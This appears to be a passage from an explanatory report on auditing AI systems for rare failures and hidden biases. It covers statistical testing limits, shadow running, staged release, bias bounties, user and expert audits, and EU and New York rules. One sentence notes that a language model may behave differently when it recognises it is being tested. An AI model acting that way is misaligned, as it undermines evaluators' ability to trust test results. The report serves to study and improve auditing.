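If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

The limit is much weaker for small groups. The table shows what 3,000 randomly chosen street scenes without a failure would establish if 10% of scenes contain a cyclist, 20% of cyclists ride at dusk and 4% tow a child trailer.

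| Group | Scenes tested | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Cyclists | 300 | 1% |
| Cyclists at dusk | 60 | 4.9% |
| Cyclists with child trailers | 12 | 22% |

Testing for serious but rare harms requires a very large sample. American roads have a little over one death for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death. A major software change could make the earlier miles poor evidence about the new version.

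The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 scenes come from 30 drives, and the scenes within each drive are nearly identical, they may provide little more information than 30 tests, which would raise the limit to about 10%. A judge that misses failures also raises the limit, which doubles to 6/n if the judge misses half of them.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A million successful tests in the simulated city give a limit of 0.0003%, but only for that city. A language model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

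### Introducing a system in stages

Automotive engineers have terms for what these methods miss. The terms come from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when every part of a vehicle works as designed. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or safe. A cyclist at dusk is an unknown hazardous scenario for the company's detector. An audit that found the problem would make it a known hazardous scenario, and successful retraining would make it a known safe one. Under the standard, developers should reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to eliminate every unknown.

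Shadow running lets developers look for unknown scenarios without exposing anyone to the system's decisions. The system receives real inputs and the developers record its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Suppose ten cars with human drivers each pass 50 cyclists a day while the detector runs in the background. On the first day, about 100 of the 500 cyclists will be riding at dusk, and the detector will miss about 60 of those 100.

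The company still has to notice when the detector misses a cyclist. The detector will have recorded an empty road, so the developers need something to compare that record with. They could look for moments when the driver swerved or braked but the detector had reported nothing. They could also look for cyclists it recognised at close range but had missed a few seconds earlier.

Shadow running can't reveal the consequences of acting on an output. A company could give a new chatbot real users' questions and compare its replies with those of the current version. This might well expose a sudden increase in mentions of goblins, but the company wouldn't see how people respond to the new replies. Similarly, a bank that runs a lending model in shadow doesn't learn whether applicants its staff rejected would have repaid a loan.

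A small release shows the consequences of a missed fault, but it also exposes some people to them. A developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000, according to the rule of three. The developer could still fail to recognise the fault, so somebody also has to read complaints and look for changes in the model's replies. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests combining such field testing with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to see whether those weaknesses matter in regular use.

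Monitoring after release also provides better data for the Good–Turing estimate, because the failures come from actual use. Suppose 40 of the first 500 reported failures have a cause that appears only once, and 150 of the first 5,000 do. The estimated chance that the next report will have a new cause has fallen from 8% to 3%. If it had stayed near 8%, the developer would have reason to delay a wider release.

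Early users and conditions may differ from later ones, though. If the cyclist company released its detector in one northern city in May, most commuters would ride home in daylight until the autumn, so several months of monitoring might reveal very few of the failures likely in December.

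## What do outside testers, users and regulators add?

People outside a development team know different things from the developers, and usually have less to lose if they find a fault. Regulators can require a company to look for bias, but a test that covers only a fixed list of biases will miss any others.

### Users know about cases that developers don't

In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's image-cropping model treated some groups unfairly. Twitter then analysed the model and confirmed the problem. Expert audits often miss serious faults that ordinary users detect soon after release, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). Some faults appear only when people use a system in a particular way, and others look harmless to anyone who doesn't know the context.

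*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) attributes users' success partly to their lived experience. Users also choose what to investigate, whereas crowd workers hired for an audit usually do tasks that someone else designed.

Companies also have an incentive not to search thoroughly for biases, because finding a serious one may mean replacing the dataset or withdrawing the product.

But users rarely see the synthetic data behind a system. A cyclist could report that a car failed to detect her at dusk, but she could not know about the programmer's timetable. By the time she reported it, the company would already have trained the detector and put it on the road.

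### Twitter paid people to look for bias

In August 2021, Twitter held the first known bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding biases. It gave entrants its image-cropping model and code, and one week to compete for part of a $7,000 prize pool. Twitter had trained the model on real eye-tracking data to predict which part of a picture people would look at first.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes entries that went well beyond the race and gender biases the company had already studied. The winner showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Another entrant found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs. Others found that it favoured emojis with lighter skin, and English over Arabic script in memes.

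*Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* describes one entrant's test for class bias on Dollar Street, a collection of real photographs labelled by household income. The model favoured expensive objects but cheap rooms, so even someone who suspected class bias might have guessed its direction wrong.

*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes a search in late 2024 that found five bounty programmes, all run by American organisations. Twitter was the only company to have run one on its own AI tool. A 2022 contest, which used 15,000 images that included synthetic faces, tested only for bias on named attributes. Entrants built a model to label skin tone, gender and age, and were scored partly on how evenly it performed across those labels. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results from the contest.

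### Testers from nine countries wrote their own lists

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a larger exercise in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. They invited 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to look for cultural bias in four language models. Another 308 people took part online. The testers wrote the prompts themselves and acted as ordinary users rather than attackers.

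| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Replies flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flags that annotators accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) found that 86.1% of the accepted examples of biased answers from the in-person event needed only one prompt. It also found that flattering questions worked particularly well, such as asking which South Korean province had the prettiest people. A developer checking for insults might never have tried such a question.

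Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted examples, and English prompts produced the rest. This suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English, but IMDA notes that the testers' language skills affected the result. The totals also don't measure how often ordinary users would get a biased reply, because the testers were trying to get biased replies. All four models tested are now old.

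The experts first agreed on the main biases to look for in each country, so the exercise wasn't a completely open search. But people who lived in those countries drew up the lists. India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

### A bounty that checks claims automatically

Human judges graded the entries in Twitter's contest, which would be slow for a contest that never closed. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a program that checks each claim of bias and repairs the model.

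1. The company publishes its current model, f, and keeps a set of labelled data that entrants can't see.
2. An entrant submits a rule, g, that picks out a subgroup, and a model, h, that is meant to do better on it.
3. On the held-out data, the program measures the subgroup's share of all cases, μ, and how far h reduces the error rate within it, Δ.
4. It accepts the entry if μ × Δ is at least ¾ε. The company chooses ε, the size of overall improvement that it wants to be sure of catching.
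5. The updated model uses h for cases in the subgroup and f for all others.
6. If the update makes the model worse for a subgroup from an earlier entry, the program goes back to a better earlier version for that subgroup.

Suppose an entrant notices that the cyclist detector does badly at dusk, and the company checks the entry on real street scenes. Dusk scenes make up 20% of these. The detector is wrong in 6% of the dusk scenes because it misses 60% of the cyclists, while the entrant's model is wrong in 2%. Then μ × Δ = 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.0075, so the program accepts the entry.

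Requiring a rule prevents entrants from submitting a handful of cherry-picked mistakes. They must also submit a better model to show that the mistakes are avoidable, since some may not be. A face recogniser will do badly on blurred photographs, for example, but perhaps no model could do better.

With high probability, the program accepts every entry that would lower the overall error rate by at least ε, and every entry it accepts lowers it by at least ε/2. It can therefore accept at most 2/ε entries (200 in this example), so the company can cap its total payments in advance. If entries stop succeeding, either the model is close to the best possible for that data or none of the entrants can show otherwise.

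The proof asks for a lot of held-out data:

n = 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

U is the maximum number of entries and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For a thousand entries, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, n is about 690 million. Allowing a million entries raises it by only about two-thirds, so the cost comes mainly from wanting to detect small improvements. (This is a worst case, and the paper mentions refinements that would cut the figure about tenfold.)

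A more serious limit is that the held-out data must come from the population on which the model will be used. Globus-Harris and colleagues say their method can't correct a bias that comes from gathering the wrong dataset. If the cyclist company checked entries on its simulated scenes, it would reject the model that works at dusk, because those scenes contain no cyclists at dusk.

The program could also reject a fix because the group it helps is small. For example, cyclists with child trailers appear in 0.4% of real scenes, and the detector misses 70% of these cyclists. Even a perfect fix would give only μ × Δ = 0.004 × 0.7 = 0.0028.

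Globus-Harris and colleagues tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams, using real American census data. One of the most successful teams reduced its model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7%. Almost all of that reduction came from its first two subgroups, men and women, so the team had probably just replaced a weak starting model. Thirteen more subgroups, including estate agents and office clerks, lowered the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points. Teams that combined automated searches with their own exploration of the data did better than teams that used automated searches alone. The exercise left out the protection against overfitting to the held-out data, so the smallest gains may not be real.

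### User audits have their own blind spots

People without technical training can lead large audits if they have suitable tools, according to a 2022 study by Lam and colleagues described in *MonitrLLM* (2026). *WeAudit* (2025) presents one such tool, which guides users through testing image generators and reporting what they find. In a several-week field study, its users found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and developers considered the reports useful.

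AI assistance can make users more productive but less critical. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to find failures in conversational shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested tests, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. Their help raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change, and the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. People using the agents could therefore miss a bias that the agents don't recognise.

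Trust can have a similar effect. In workshops described in *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), participants audited a search system that had previously given them good results. They largely accepted its manipulated rankings unless someone prompted them to look closely.

Users can also share the bias they are supposed to find. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play simulated people of different races, genders and political views. The researchers gave these personas everyday choices, such as whether to visit a tent at a fishing tournament, and collected 506 cases in which the groups chose differently. Non-binary personas repeatedly chose the more private option, for example, and very conservative ones tended to avoid digital services. (The researchers could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed no difference,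 and didn't correct for the repeated attempts, so some cases may be chance.)

They then showed 500 real people pairs of these cases and asked which case in each pair more deserved a review for AI bias. In one case, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, while another thought it was realistic. Although the instructions said the differences came from AI characters, participants often judged whether they were plausible for real groups.

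Reviewer bias is a particular worry with simulated survey respondents, because reviewers can easily approve an exaggerated difference between groups if it matches what they already believe.

### Who does the work and who sets the rules?

Twitter's contest paid five winners a total of $7,000 and the other 25 or so entrants nothing. Split equally among all entrants, the money would have come to roughly $230 each for up to a week's work. Kucenko and colleagues report that the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, also criticized the lack of any reward for the people whose complaints had led to the contest.

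Besides the prizes, companies have to pay for someone to check every report. In Singapore, the annotators rejected about 40% of the reports. IMDA describes human testing as very resource-intensive and is looking for ways to automate it.

How much access companies should give outsiders is also disputed. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that Twitter opened a fairly unimportant algorithm that people could already test by posting pictures. Opening the model that selected posts for users' timelines would have mattered much more. Outsiders' access to information about leading models isn't clearly improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the transparency of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems, declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

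The organiser also decides what counts as a bias. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. Participants in a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties saw a conflict of interest in companies running their own. The researchers argued that the affected communities should own the bounties. Winners so far have mostly had technical backgrounds, although several contests required no coding.

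Prizes can also draw people towards biases that the organisers already know how to measure. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) offered $10,000 for work on gaps in real map data. The three main prizes, worth $8,500 in total, were for matching scores that the organisers had calculated, while only $500 was for finding an important pattern that the automatic bias scorer missed.

### European law asks for a search, but not yet

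Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must examine these data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Testing only for sex and race isn't enough, because the article doesn't limit the possible biases to a list of attributes. Developers must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. The data must suit the place and setting in which people will use the system.

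No company has to comply with Article 10 yet, so there is no evidence on how well companies do. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin.

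The amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help developers build real reference sets that record sensitive attributes. The 2024 version allowed them to use such attributes only if other data, including synthetic data, weren't adequate for detecting bias. That condition needs care because synthetic records can hide the bias an auditor is looking for, as in the example of the bank that doesn't record race.

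### New York names the categories to test

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

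The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 40% of men and 38% of women, the ratio for women is 0.95. The same tool could select only 10% of applicants over 60, and the audit would not have to include this because the groups aren't defined by age. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a poor ratio.

Even a duty to test a short list can be hard to enforce. In 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. They couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in their decisions to be covered. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found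 one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

A duty to search for unknown biases would be even harder to enforce. Anyone can see whether a published audit includes a ratio for women, but a careless search may produce the same report as a thorough one that finds nothing. Technical standards could make the European duty clearer by listing what to check, but developers might then treat the standard as another fixed list. Regulators could instead ask for evidence about the search, such as how often it found planted biases, or the results of a tool that scores every recorded attribute, like the one from Johns Hopkins and the FDA.

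A list is still useful because it lets people compare tools and makes employers check for forms of discrimination known to be common. The best arrangement is probably a short compulsory list plus a duty to search further.

British guidance on synthetic data takes the broader approach but carries no penalties. *AI Insights* calls it a common misconception that synthetic data avoid bias, and recommends evaluating them as rigorously as real data. It also warns developers about configuring synthetic training and test sets in the same way, which was the cyclist company's mistake.

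### What a dataset's documentation should include

The UK Statistics Authority asks producers of synthetic data to be open about their methods, and *AI Insights* recommends documenting each version of a dataset so that others can evaluate and recreate it. Good records would let an outsider check the following.

| What the developer records | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Generator, version and settings | Whether it has known biases, or a low temperature that reduces variety |
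| Prompts, scripts and random seeds | Which cases nobody asked it to produce |
| Source data, with dates and places | Which people or situations the original data missed |
| Filters, with a sample of rejected items | Whether they discard one kind of item more than others |
| Intended use and known gaps | Whether a new use depends on something missing |

The sample of rejected items is easy to overlook. If a filter has removed most of the dialogues in a regional dialect, no one can tell from the finished dataset whether the generator wrote more of them, and a developer who tries to fix the gap may change the generator instead of the filter.

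Developers can record the choices that caused a gap even if they don't know the gap exists. If the cyclist company had published its scripts, an outsider could have seen in the timetable that every cyclist was home before dusk. The outsider could not have learned this from a summary stating that cyclists followed "realistic traffic patterns". Some records have to stay private, especially when the source data describe patients, but an independent auditor could still inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.
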